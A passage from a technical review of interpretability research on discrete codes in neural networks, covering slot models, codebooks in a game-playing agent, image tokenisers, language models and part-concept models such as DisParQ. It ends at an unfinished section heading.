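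Hsu and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The full model had an average modularity of 0.76 over four datasets. Without the penalty on weights, the average fell to 0.63. An ordinary autoencoder, which has no lists of permitted values, scored 0.40. Making all the numbers share one list lowered the full model's average to 0.68, although it made almost no difference on Shapes3D. They write that they don't understand why the method performs as well as it does.

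Cliff, the method of Barin Pacela and colleagues, has a clearer rationale because it follows from the theorem about jumps in the density of the factors. In practice, it looks for steep slopes in the density instead of true jumps. One term in its training loss favours variables whose density changes sharply at only a few values. Another penalises steep slopes whose positions shift when the other variables change. A third keeps each variable spread out, because a model could otherwise satisfy the first term by mapping every image to a single point.

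The team tested Cliff on pictures of two balls whose positions had the jumps that the theorem requires. The learned variables had an average correlation of 71% with the true coordinates, compared with 61% for the better of two rivals. The match was far from perfect even though the assumption about jumps held, presumably because the theorem applies to a map that meets its conditions exactly and training doesn't always find one. On Shapes3D, Cliff had a DCI disentanglement score of 80.3 out of 100, compared with 70.6 and 69.7 for two other methods. The factors in Shapes3D don't clearly have such jumps, so the criterion seems to be useful somewhat beyond the theorem's assumptions.

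It is hard to say whether Cliff or QLAE is better. Hsu and colleagues report a DCI disentanglement of 0.81 for QLAE on Shapes3D, almost the same as Cliff's. But the two papers report different scores for the same older method, β-VAE (0.61 and 0.70), so differences in set-up alone can change the score by 0.09.

### Codes for the properties of objects

Each Shapes3D image has one object. When an image has several, a model has to separate them before it can assign codes to their properties. Wu and colleagues' Neural Language of Thought Model does this with slots, blocks and a codebook for each block.

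One experiment used an odd-one-out task. Each image had four flat shapes, one per quadrant, and one of them had a colour or shape that none of the others shared. A small network had to find it from the model's codes. This network was trained on nine shapes and four colours, then tested on three new shapes and three new colours, all of which the underlying model had already seen. The network was right 99% of the time with the code vectors and 68% with SysBinder's continuous blocks. With the index numbers of a VQ-VAE, it did no better than guessing.

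When the network received the index numbers of Wu and colleagues' own codes instead of the vectors, accuracy dropped to 47%. They explain that two codes may both stand for blue, and that their vectors are similar but their index numbers don't show this. This also makes the codes harder for people to read, because a list of active codes is a list of index numbers. Someone who has looked up codes 12 and 40 and found that both mean blue still can't tell from its number what code 41 means.

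The results also depended on the number of blocks and codes. Wu and colleagues trained a second network to generate new scenes as sequences of codes, then checked 128 of its pictures by hand to see whether exactly one object was the odd one out. The scenes were correct 2% of the time with two blocks per slot, 75% with eight, and 55% with 16. Enlarging each codebook from 64 codes to 256 lowered the figure from 75% to 33%, and with fewer than 32 codes the model produced black images. Wu and colleagues suspect that more blocks and codes need a larger generating network, which they kept at one size, so the codes themselves may not have caused the decline at the higher settings.

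### Clustering first, codes second

*Neural Concept Binder* takes a different route to discrete codes. It first trains SysBinder in the usual way, with continuous blocks, and makes them discrete only afterwards. This takes three steps:

1. The trained model processes a set of images that each contain one object, and the method keeps the slot with the strongest attention.
2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups the vectors that each block produced. It looks for dense regions and decides for itself how many clusters there are. Every cluster becomes a code, such as H5 for the fifth cluster of block H.
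3. For each code, the method stores the average vector and some typical examples in a lookup table. When a new object arrives, each of its blocks gets the code of the nearest stored vector.

On CLEVR, this reduces the description of an object from 2,048 continuous numbers to at most 16 codes. To find out how much information survives, the paper trained decision trees to predict the objects' properties from the codes, using between 20 and 2,000 labelled examples. The table shows the average accuracy:

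| Representation | CLEVR, 2,000 examples | CLEVR, 20 examples | CLEVR-Easy, 2,000 examples | CLEVR-Easy, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous | 98.9% | 79.1% | 99.8% | 64.9% |
| Neural Concept Binder | 97.3% | 88.6% | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| SysBinder, made discrete gradually in training | 88.9% | 58.6% | 95.8% | 54.6% |
| SysBinder, made discrete after training by choosing the best-matching prototype | 86.2% | 49.8% | 92.5% | 62.6% |
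| Neural Language of Thought Model | 54.1% | 41.5% | 84.4% | 37.1% |

The codes are almost as informative as the continuous blocks when there are plenty of examples, and more informative when there are few. This is probably because clustering removes small variations that would interfere with the decision tree. A version of SysBinder trained with discrete choices from the start scored 36.5% on CLEVR, the same as guessing. It apparently helps to train a model without this constraint before making its representation discrete. The clustering algorithm also matters. With K-means, accuracy on CLEVR after 20 examples was 73.5% instead of 88.6%.

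However, a decision tree can combine many codes, so high accuracy means only that the 16 codes together contain the information. Individual codes may still mix several properties.

A harder test uses Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. In one puzzle, every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The solver is given up to ten example pictures for each digit, learns from their codes which properties go with which digit, and then identifies the digits in the grid's 51 filled cells. A standard search program then fills in the empty cells. A single misread picture can make the puzzle unsolvable. If the solver misread 1% of the pictures, independently of one another, about 40% of the puzzles would contain a mistake.

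With ten examples per digit, the codes of *Neural Concept Binder* solved 63% of the puzzles on CLEVR-Easy and 38% on CLEVR. SysBinder's own discrete codes solved none. A slot model trained with labels for every property solved 44% on CLEVR-Easy and 78% on CLEVR. Oddly, the labelled model did worse on the easier scenes. The paper suggests that having several codes for the same property protected the unlabelled model from some errors. Neural Concept Binder's results also varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points on both datasets, so a single run could produce much better or much worse codes than the averages suggest.

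### Reading and correcting the codes

*Neural Concept Binder* also gives an example of what a person might learn from the codes. A neural network that received only the codes as input learned to sort pictures of single objects into three classes, each defined by a rule. A standard attribution method then identified the codes that most influenced its decisions. A reader looked at examples of those codes and put the network's rule into words.

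| True rule | Meanings of the influential codes | The reader's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | Gray; red or gray; large; gray; gray | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | Cube; small; small; small; small | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | Sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

The summaries are close, but each leaves out one property. The codes for that property may have been hard to read or may have fallen below the cut-off for influence. The summaries could also describe the network accurately, since "large and gray" is enough to tell the first class from the other two, and the network may not have had to use shape. Testing the network on a large gray sphere would help decide between these explanations.

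The individual codes are less tidy than the summaries. One code covers both red and gray, and another covers blue, green and purple. Gray also appears in four blocks, a redundancy that compactness measures. On CLEVR-Easy, the block for shape has three clear codes and one ambiguous one. Some blocks produce far more clusters than the rest, partly because they hold an object's position, which varies continuously and has no natural clusters.

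Besides merging duplicate codes, a person can delete ones that mean nothing. The paper tested two kinds of correction. In one, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, described the example objects for each code. The method deleted a code if its examples had no property in common and merged two codes if all of their examples shared one. The other kind, which the paper labels "human", in fact came from a decision tree trained on the true properties, and the method deleted the codes that this tree hardly used. These are the percentages of Sudoku puzzles solved before and after:

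| Codes | CLEVR-Easy, 1 example | CLEVR-Easy, 10 examples | CLEVR, 1 example | CLEVR, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6% | 63% | 0% | 38% |
| Corrected by GPT-4 | 35% | 62% | 1% | 28% |
| Corrected by the simulated human | 54% | 70% | 3% | 49% |

GPT-4 helped a lot when CLEVR-Easy puzzles came with only one example per digit, but it made the results worse on CLEVR with ten examples. Its descriptions were inconsistent, so the method deleted useful codes. A current model would probably describe coloured solids more reliably. The simulated human improved every result, but it had access to the true properties, so its figures are a better estimate of what well-informed corrections could achieve than of what people do.

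Codes that people can identify can help remove a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue. In another test, every large cube in the first class was gray in the training pictures. The network was 99% accurate on pictures with this bias and 79% accurate on pictures where those cubes could be any colour. Setting the codes for gray to zero and retraining reduced the reliance on colour, and worked better than training the network to avoid those codes in its explanations. The codes that looked gray must therefore have carried much of the information about grayness that the network used.

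### How many slots a model gets

All of these models depend on slots that hold whole objects, and whether slots do so depends on how many the designer chooses. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, tried 225 combinations of the number of slots used in training and the number used in testing on CLEVR, with three runs of each.

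Zimmermann and colleagues needed scores that distinguish splitting an object from merging two, so they looked at pairs of pixels. Precision is the share of pairs in the same slot that belong to the same object. Recall is the share of pairs from the same object that are in the same slot. Take a cube and a ball that cover four pixels each. If one slot holds both, it contains 28 pairs, in 12 of which both pixels belong to the same object, so precision is 43% and recall is 100%. If each object is split evenly between two slots of its own, precision is 100%, but 4 of the 12 pairs stay together, so recall is 33%. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted both scores for chance agreement. The usual measure, the adjusted Rand index, combines precision and recall and can give the same value for a model that splits objects and a model that merges them.

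CLEVR scenes contain up to ten objects, so eleven slots are enough for the objects and the background. Models trained with about that many performed well. With far more slots, precision stayed high and recall fell, which means the models cut objects into pieces. The pieces weren't random; different sides of a cube, for example, could go to different slots. With too few slots, both scores fell because the models merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training fixed neither problem, but a model trained with a suitable number could be given extra slots later with little harm.

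Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether a model has kept objects whole. Unlike the stripes described earlier, split objects don't raise the reconstruction error, so they are harder to notice. Across the models of Zimmermann and colleagues, reconstruction quality correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with the adjusted Rand index.

Two changes made the number of slots matter less. The first was to train the model to draw the scene from a new viewpoint instead of redrawing the same image. Recall then dropped noticeably only with extreme numbers of slots, such as 48 when five would be enough. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the parts of an object always change viewpoint together, so the model gains nothing by separating them. The second change was to mark the objects with boxes in the first frame of a video, which is effective but means the model no longer learns without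 labels.

More recent papers adjust the number of slots automatically. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) argues that nothing in slot attention's training explicitly favours one slot per object, since several slots can share an object as long as the reconstruction improves. For video models, it proposes starting with a few slots and adding more where the reconstruction is worst. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge slots during training if their attention overlaps. *QASA* selects slots for each image by how much of each slot's attention falls on patches where that slot has the largest share. These methods improve the scores, but they don't settle what should count as an object. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a tree, which is one object to someone counting trees and hundreds to someone counting leaves.

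### From rendered scenes to photographs

Rendered scenes suit these models unusually well, a concern Hsu and colleagues raise about their own results. The factors in their datasets take separate values and the images have almost no noise, as in their model. One of their four datasets, MPI3D, comes from a real robotic apparatus. QLAE's modularity there was 0.61, compared with 0.95 on Shapes3D, and its DCI disentanglement fell further, from 0.81 to 0.36. It still outperformed the older methods on MPI3D. QLAE's modularity was also lower on the two rendered datasets that were harder than Shapes3D, at 0.71 and 0.78, so not all of the drop is due to the camera.

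Surface texture causes a similar decline in slot models. Wu and colleagues compared several of them by the adjusted Rand index, where 100 is a perfect match with the true objects and 0 is chance. When plain solids were replaced with textured ones, the score fell from 86 to 25 for the original slot attention, from 93 to 78 for SysBinder, and from 91 to 71 for their own model. The newer designs score much better on textured scenes, but these scenes are still simple compared with a photograph of a street. When Wu and colleagues used scans of real shoes, bottles and cups, their standard model generated smoothed-out objects, and a larger version did noticeably better.

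Researchers often use the true factors to set up the model as well as to score it. Barin Pacela and colleagues chose Cliff's settings by its disentanglement score, which requires knowing the factors. Designers of slot models typically match the number of slots to the number of objects in the data. For photographs, researchers would have to make these choices without knowing the factors, and the experiments on slots and blocks suggest that bad choices hurt performance. On everyday photographs, *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) found that going from 7 slots to 80 made every measure of performance much worse. *Neural Concept Binder* has less of this problem at the clustering stage, where it chose its settings without labels and the algorithm's default settings worked about as well.

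The successes on rendered scenes show that training without labels can produce units that match simple properties, but they are weak evidence of how often it will do so in photographs. The failures probably generalise to photographs better than the successes do. CLEVR has only eight colours, all clearly different, yet one code still covered both red and gray. Photographs contain continuous ranges of colour under changing light, which should make mixed codes more common.

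## Inspections of codebooks in trained models

Most codebooks belong to models whose designers wanted good pictures, text or game play and did little to make individual codes readable. Researchers have no list of true factors to score these codes against, so they have to work out what the codes stand for from examples and replacement tests.

### The codes of a game-playing agent

Eaton and colleagues inspected single codes most directly. They studied IRIS, an agent that learns to play games by practising in its own simulation of them. In IRIS, a VQ-VAE with 512 codes describes each frame, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the codes of the next frame. They trained IRIS on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and recorded 127,434 steps of play from 714 episodes.

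They used Grad-CAM to find the part of the frame that each code responded to. Grad-CAM uses gradients to score how much each region of an image matters to a chosen part of a network. They produced a heatmap over the frame for one code at a time, masking the others. They discarded the 90% of heatmaps that were zero everywhere, which left 205,231 heatmaps covering 477 of the codes.

They then cropped the high-scoring regions and used ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, to convert each crop into a vector. Their consistency score for a code is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of its crops and the mean of those vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

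Most codes' crops scored barely higher than crops picked at random. Of the ten highest-scoring codes with at least 500 crops, only a handful formed clear clusters, and some formed more than one. When Eaton and colleagues looked at the crops, a few codes stood out. One mostly marked grass, another water and another stone, though all three had exceptions. Code 46 marked the numbers in the player's inventory. Two pairs of codes were very consistent in frames where both codes appeared, but each pair occurred in only about 0.1% of frames, and one pair occurred in only a single episode.

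Eaton and colleagues attribute this to how the VQ-VAE learns. Training optimises the codes jointly to rebuild the whole frame, so nothing requires each code to stand for one thing. The encoder is also deep enough for the vector at every position to depend on the entire image, so the code for a corner containing a tree may carry information about water on the other side. They conclude that vector quantisation alone doesn't make a model interpretable and suggest that training must also tie the codes to meanings, though they did not try this.

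Their method may have missed some consistent codes. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so an empty heatmap doesn't prove that a code had no effect, and this step removed nine tenths of the evidence. They also computed the heatmaps at the decoder's input, after the lookup, so a heatmap may show where a code changes the redrawn frame, but not what led the encoder to select it. ResNet50 may be unreliable on small crops of blocky game graphics, since it was trained on photographs and might give different vectors to the same creature on two backgrounds. It probably works best on uniform textures, which may be why grass, water and stone did well. The score can also be high for an inconsistent code. If half of a code's crops had one vector and half had another at right angles to it, the code would still score 0.71.

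A second study of IRIS, the bachelor's thesis *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, 2025), reached a similar conclusion without Grad-CAM or ResNet50. Lu trained the agent on four Atari games, replaced one of the 16 codes in a frame and compared the redrawn frames. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, placing code 191 at one position changed the paddle and in one case the ball too. The location and form of the change depended on the other codes in the frame, and changing one property of an object usually took several codes. The decoder also drew plausible Breakout frames from codes that none of the recorded frames had used, so it seems to supply much of the picture itself.

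Lu also tried to find which positions hold the ball's location, but the two methods gave different answers. The replacement tests are more informative because they show directly that some codes affect more than one object.

The codes can still contain the information jointly. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained linear probes on IRIS in Breakout. A probe on the transformer, which receives each frame only as codes, explained about 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position, while a probe on the raw pixels did worse than always guessing the average. Probes could read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both the transformer and the raw pixels, so the ball result is better evidence that the codes hold useful information.

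### Codes in image generators

Many image generators start with a tokeniser, usually a variant of the VQ-VAE, which turns pictures into codes. A second network then learns to produce new arrangements of those codes. In *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) compared the codes of five tokenisers with labels for the whole objects, parts and sub-parts in photographs. Guessing the label that most often accompanies each code was right 4% to 7% of the time for parts, and 2% to 4% of the time for both whole objects and sub-parts.

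Chan and colleagues have only weak support for their conclusion that codes mostly represent parts of objects, because each level has its own set of labels, which affects how easy the labels are to guess. When they also measured how much of the uncertainty about a label a code removes, parts came last for all five tokenisers. The low accuracy is partly due to the labels, which in this analysis record what an image contains but not where, so a code in the sky above a car counts towards "wheel". Still, nearly every code in these codebooks appeared in the first 100 images, which suggests that codes stand for common textures and edges more than for particular things.

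*Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), looks for combinations of codes instead. Its method, CORTEX, explains a category such as a species of bird in four steps:

1. VQGAN, an image generator with a codebook, produces pictures of each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Each picture is a 16 by 16 grid of codes.
2. A new classifier learns to name the category from the grid of code vectors. The best version is right 53% of the time.
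3. Gradients show which positions in a picture most affect the classifier's answer, and the method keeps the codes at the top 20.
4. The 100 codes that recur most often in these lists, across all pictures of the category, become its explanation.

To test the explanations, Yang and colleagues masked the patches with these codes in new pictures and measured how much the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers fell. For comparison, they masked the 100 codes that were simply the most frequent in pictures of the category. The table shows the results for the version of CORTEX with a convolutional classifier:

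| Image classifier | Accuracy before masking | Drop with CORTEX's codes | Drop with the most frequent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.6% | 45.4 points | 42.2 points |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 46.6 points | 41.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 9.5 points | 7.3 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 36.0 points | 33.2 points |

Masking CORTEX's codes did slightly more damage than masking the frequent codes, although it hid only about 42 patches per picture instead of about 64. With a transformer as the classifier in step 2, CORTEX still masked fewer patches, but the drops were about the same as for the frequent codes. Because the test hides regions of the picture, it shows that the codes lie on important regions, such as a bird's head, but not that any code means "head".

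Yang and colleagues also used CORTEX to look for bias in DALL-E mini, a text-to-image model. They generated 10,000 pictures each of black and white doctors, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and selected ten codes for each group. In 2,000 pictures generated from the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital", codes associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per picture on average, and those associated with black doctors appeared 2.32 times. According to the paper, the pictures consistently showed white male doctors.

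The direction of the bias is believable, but its size depends on the settings. When the selection used the top five positions in each picture instead of the top 20, the averages were 4.80 and 2.35, so the ratio fell from nearly four to about two. Some codes in the first group could also be common in hospital pictures, whoever is in them.

CORTEX's success is evidence against reading codes one by one. If single codes had stable meanings, a person could find the ones for a bird's head by looking up examples. CORTEX instead needs many labelled pictures and a trained network, and the labels supply the concepts. It also selects codes that help to separate the categories it was given, so different categories could produce a different list. The classifier's accuracy does not show that quantisation has made anything readable, since a classifier can find patterns in dense features too.

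In some newer tokenisers, a code's meaning depends on its position in the sequence. TiTok, for example, describes a whole image with 32 codes from a codebook of 4,096, and these positions don't correspond to places in the image. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted photographs by properties such as lighting and found that only a few of the 32 positions differed much between the groups. Copying the code at the right position from one picture into another reliably transferred background blur, lighting or image quality, even between unrelated pictures. Pose transferred only sometimes. A person who looked up every appearance of one code, regardless of position, would presumably mix several meanings.

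The number of times a code appears in an image can also correspond to what the image shows. In the examples in *Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025), images with six copies of code 65 show birds and images with twelve copies of code 162 show dogs. Other codes may track something that people wouldn't think to look for. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) damaged 1,000 images in ten steps, for example by adding noise, and found a small set of codes whose frequency shifted predictably with the damage.

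### Codebooks in language models

The best evidence for readable codes comes from language models. Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into language models, then kept training the models so that they would adapt to the codes. At each codebook, the model replaces its vector with the sum of the k closest codes.

One model was trained on digit strings from an artificial machine, so its codes could be checked against the machine's true states. When a code for a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron for each state, set to catch the same share of that state's occurrences, was right 70.5% of the time. Each layer had only 128 neurons, fewer than the states and state-and-digit combinations that the codes marked. But this model used one code at a time throughout, and its generated strings followed the machine's rules in only 64% of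 steps, compared with 97% for the original model.

The same approach worked on ordinary text, with a smaller drop in performance. In language models trained on Wikipedia articles and children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months of the year, names starting with "B", and topics such as football. They selected codes that seemed to follow simple word patterns, and these matched the patterns with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. In the Wikipedia model, which has 410 million parameters, the codebooks reduced accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

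They then turned on the codes for a topic while the Wikipedia model wrote new text. In the milder version, the topic code replaced one of the eight active codes in each codebook that had a code for the topic. In the stronger version, it replaced all eight. The table shows how often the generated texts mentioned the topic:

| Topic | No change | One code replaced per codebook | All codes replaced |
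|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

These large effects support the labels people gave the codes. The topic often appeared many words later, where it fitted the text. But the milder intervention for football used 18 codes in different parts of the network, so the model has no single code for football. Some codes are also active on unexpected words. One that seemed to be about fighting was active on "the" but not on "quarrel" right after it, possibly because the model stores information at nearby words. Tamkin and colleagues picked the topic codes by hand from those active on more than half of the words in a passage. Their results show that language models can have readable codes, but not what proportion of codes are readable.

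A codebook can also be fitted to a language model without changing the model. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained 400 codes to represent vectors from the last layer of each of four models: BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. The words that share a code form a concept, which is used to explain the model's classification of a text. The team used film reviews, toxic comments and news stories to compare these concepts with groups from K-means and from hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar vectors.

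Three other language models ranked the explanations. Hierarchical clustering had the best average rank in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the codebook in four and K-means in one. The codebook did better than K-means in ten. For a story about a swimming relay, the codebook produced a group with words like "freestyle" and "Thorpe" (a swimmer), while the K-means group was mostly punctuation and function words.

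A second test gave a different ranking. Yu and colleagues removed a concept's direction from the model's vectors and measured how much the accuracy of a probe for the task fell. K-means caused the largest drop in seven combinations and the codebook in five. They suspect that K-means finds directions in crowded regions of the space, where removing any direction is disruptive, whether or not it is meaningful. If so, the removal test is a poor measure of meaning, even in the combinations where the codebook did well.

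The codebook's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. With 300,000 tokens it needed about 50 gigabytes, while hierarchical clustering exceeded the 512 gigabytes available. Its groups were otherwise comparable to those from clustering, perhaps because the method uses K-means to set its starting codes. The study did not use the codes to steer the models, so it provides less evidence about what the codes do than the experiments of Tamkin and colleagues.

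### Codes for actions in video

Some video models learn codes for what happens between frames. One network infers a "latent action" from two consecutive frames, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and this action. Genie, a model that generates playable games, uses a small set of codes for these actions. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes how Genie learned actions from internet videos without records of which buttons players had pressed. It adds that the actions are specific to each environment, so a jump learned in a platform game doesn't carry over to a racing game.

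According to *Olaf-World* (2026), the same movement can get a different representation in each video because the usual training loss checks each prediction separately and never compares actions across videos. The representation can also carry anything that helps to predict the next frame. This may include the scene's appearance and layout and the character's body, according to *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026). *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains that simple versions of these models encode whatever varies most between frames, which may be a moving background.

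Most of these recent models use continuous vectors for actions, and *AdaWorld* (2025) argues that discrete ones are significantly ambiguous. But continuous actions can be inconsistent too. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), models trained on everyday videos learned actions that were tied to locations in the camera's view, though some changes, such as a person entering the room, transferred between videos. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), pairs of frames with similar latent actions showed similar robot behaviour, although the evidence is example images.

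It is also unclear what a code for an action should match. *CLAW* (2026) points out that in Crafter, the game used in the IRIS study, different commands can have nearly the same visible effect, and the scene can change a good deal even when the player does nothing. A code that consistently marked one visible change could therefore look inconsistent when compared with the player's commands.

Two of the papers make the learned actions more consistent by changing the training objective. *Olaf-World* matches the actions to changes in a pretrained video model's features, which are comparable across videos. *Segment to Focus* limits the prediction loss to the moving agent, and the learned actions then follow the true ones smoothly even when the background is distracting.

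### Training that favours consistent codes

What the codes have to rebuild seems to matter in still images too. In *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared codebooks trained to rebuild pixels with codebooks trained to rebuild the features of a pretrained vision model. They plotted the codes for four ImageNet categories (golden retrievers, pirate ships, valleys and sea anemones). Each pixel-trained code was shared by several categories, while the feature-trained codes grouped by category.

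This is a visual impression from a plot of four very different categories, and the pretrained model behind the plot had learned from ImageNet's category labels. The grouping of the codes may therefore come from people's labels. *SemHiTok* (2025) trained its codes on features from a model that had learned to match images with text. Patches with the same code looked alike, but the codes had lost much of the detail needed to redraw the image. Losing that detail probably makes the codes easier to understand, since small differences in pixels no longer affect which code a patch gets, but it also makes them a less complete description of the image.

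A very small codebook at the start of an image's sequence can also concentrate information about the image's category in the early positions. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (2026) allows only two codes at the first position and more at later ones. A probe on the first ten positions identified the category 43.8% of the time, compared with 27.1% when every position had the same number of codes. With all 256 positions, the figures were nearly equal, at 48.8% and 48.0%, so the restriction mostly moved the information to earlier positions. The probe used the vectors before quantisation, so the result doesn't establish that the early codes are readable.

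*Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) swaps codes between images during training to make the effects of later edits more predictable. This addresses the cause that Eaton and colleagues proposed, because the codes must work in new combinations as well as jointly rebuild the original image.

Codes trained only to rebuild pixels tend to be less consistent than codes that describe a few distinct states, as in the digit machine, or codes that rebuild features that already group similar things. The evidence is broadest for pretrained features, which help with both images and video, but none of these comparisons measures the consistency of individual codes while changing only the training target. If the features are responsible for most of the consistency, the codebook itself may contribute little.

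## Studies that ask people whether the parts make sense

Most scores for learned parts compare them with outlines drawn by annotators. A code scores well if it covers the same regions as a label such as "wing" in many photographs. This comparison is easy to run and repeat, but agreement with a list of labels is only a proxy for whether people understand the parts. A code that marks dogs' snouts would be easy to recognise, yet it would score badly if the annotators had outlined whole heads. And if an overall score counts only the best code for each label, it can be high even when most of the model's codes are unreadable.

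The simplest way to involve people is to show them examples of one unit and ask how consistent the examples look. Their answers are opinions with no right answer to check them against, and they depend on which examples the researchers show. The table of codes from *Neural Concept Binder* similarly records how a reader interpreted the codes.

A matching task has a right answer. People study examples of a unit, then choose the region of a new image where the model finds that unit. But they can choose correctly by looking for visual resemblance, without knowing how the model uses the unit.

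The third task is to predict the model's output from its units, which comes closest to the looser test of simulatability described earlier. Participants who can see the input may do well at this task without using the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the photographs in a study correctly. People who ignore the explanation and name the object they see will predict the classifier's answer about 90% of the time. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the photographs. They can also choose photographs so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, which lowers the success rate of this strategy to 50%.

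### How DisParQ describes a photograph

Pardyl and colleagues tested DisParQ, their model with 1,024 part concepts, both against part labels and with people. DisParQ uses the features of DINOv2, a vision model that learned from unlabelled photographs, and leaves DINOv2 itself unchanged. It describes a photograph in five steps:

1. DisParQ combines the patch vectors from DINOv2's last four layers and interpolates them from a 16 by 16 grid to a 32 by 32 grid.
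2. At each location, the 1,024 prototypes compete through a softmax, and the closest prototype gets the largest share. DisParQ averages each prototype's shares over the image and keeps the top 16, after an adjustment that evens out how often it uses each one.
3. These 16 compete again, and each location goes to the winner. Some of them may win nowhere.
4. For each concept, DisParQ averages the vectors in its region and subtracts the prototype, which leaves a description of how the region looks. It cuts this difference into 16 pieces and replaces each piece with one of 64 entries from codebooks that belong to that concept alone.
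5. A decoder receives the concept, appearance code and position for every location. From these it predicts the single vector with which DINOv2 summarises the whole image.

Training pushes the predicted summary towards DINOv2's own and uses no class labels or text. On ImageNet, a linear classifier was only 0.2 points less accurate with the predicted summaries than with DINOv2's. On collections of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, DisParQ lost between 0 and 2.2 points. Pardyl and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, and the concepts they showed people did not come from the ImageNet model.

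### A consistency score of 16 out of 100

On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with 40 kinds of part outlined, DisParQ scored 16.3 out of 100 for consistency. CFM, which uses features from a model trained to match images with text, scored 12.4.

Pardyl and colleagues score each pair of concept and labelled part using every image that contains either of them. In each image, they divide the area the two share by the area covered by at least one of them, then average over the images. For each of the 40 parts, they keep the concept with the highest average, and the final score is the mean of those 40 values.

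This measure is strict. Suppose four photographs show a dog's head. In two of them, a concept covers exactly the snout, which takes up 40% of the head. In the other two, the dog faces the camera and a different concept covers its snout. The first concept's overlaps with the head are 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, so it scores 20 out of 100, even though a person who saw its examples would see only snouts.

On a related score, DisParQ did worst against its rivals on close-ups in which one labelled part, almost always a head, filled the frame. DisParQ had divided that part into snout, eyes, ears and fur. Pardyl and colleagues blame the coarse labels, which seems fair for these images, but they acknowledge that DisParQ also splits some parts too finely and groups others wrongly.

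Consistency also varied with the number of concepts, falling from 16.3 to 5.8 when the dictionary grew from 1,024 concepts to 8,192. Purity, the share of an object's area that carries its concept's most common label, rose from 81.5% to 85.5%. The two scores therefore rank the two dictionaries differently, and neither shows which one people would find easier to read. The consistency score keeps only the best concept for each part, so it depends on at most 40 of the 1,024 concepts, and the rest could be meaningless without lowering it.

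Most of the lead over CFM seems to come from DINOv2. When Pardyl and colleagues ran DisParQ on the same features as CFM, it scored 13.3. But good features aren't enough to produce consistent parts, since other label-free methods scored only 4.4 to 10.2 on the same DINOv2 features as DisParQ. One of DisParQ's training terms encourages neighbouring locations with similar features to share a concept. Removing it from a simplified version lowered consistency from 15.1 to 7.2 but accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a large loss of consistency can go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured.

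### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Unlike DisParQ, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each of a model's vectors as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list. Pardyl and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, called TopK SAE, MSAE and PatchSAE, on DINOv2's patch vectors. CFM is also a sparse autoencoder. These are the results on PartImageNet, where accuracy refers to classifying the whole image:

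| Method | Units in the dictionary | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 1,024 | 89.2% | 16.3 |
| CFM | 8,192 | 72.6% | 12.4 |
| TopK SAE | 2,048 | 80.5% | 9.8 |
| MSAE | 8,192 | 85.6% | 8.1 |
| PatchSAE | 49,152 | 84.1% | 4.4 |

The methods differ in accuracy partly because they rebuild different vectors. DisParQ predicts DINOv2's summary of the image, and a classifier on the original summary is 89.3% accurate. The three sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv2 rebuild its patch vectors, and a classifier on the average of the original patch vectors is 85.7% accurate. DisParQ and MSAE each lose 0.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with the original vectors, so this comparison is not evidence that discrete codes preserve more information than MSAE's features.

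The consistency scores depend on how many units each method can use per image. This test limited every method to 16, although MSAE and PatchSAE had not been trained under that limit. An MSAE with 6,144 features scored 7.7 with 16 features per image and 13.5 with 128. Sparse autoencoders can come much closer to DisParQ's consistency, but a person would then have to read eight times as many features. DisParQ's clearest advantage is that its descriptions are both short and fairly consistent.

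### What 120 people could recognise

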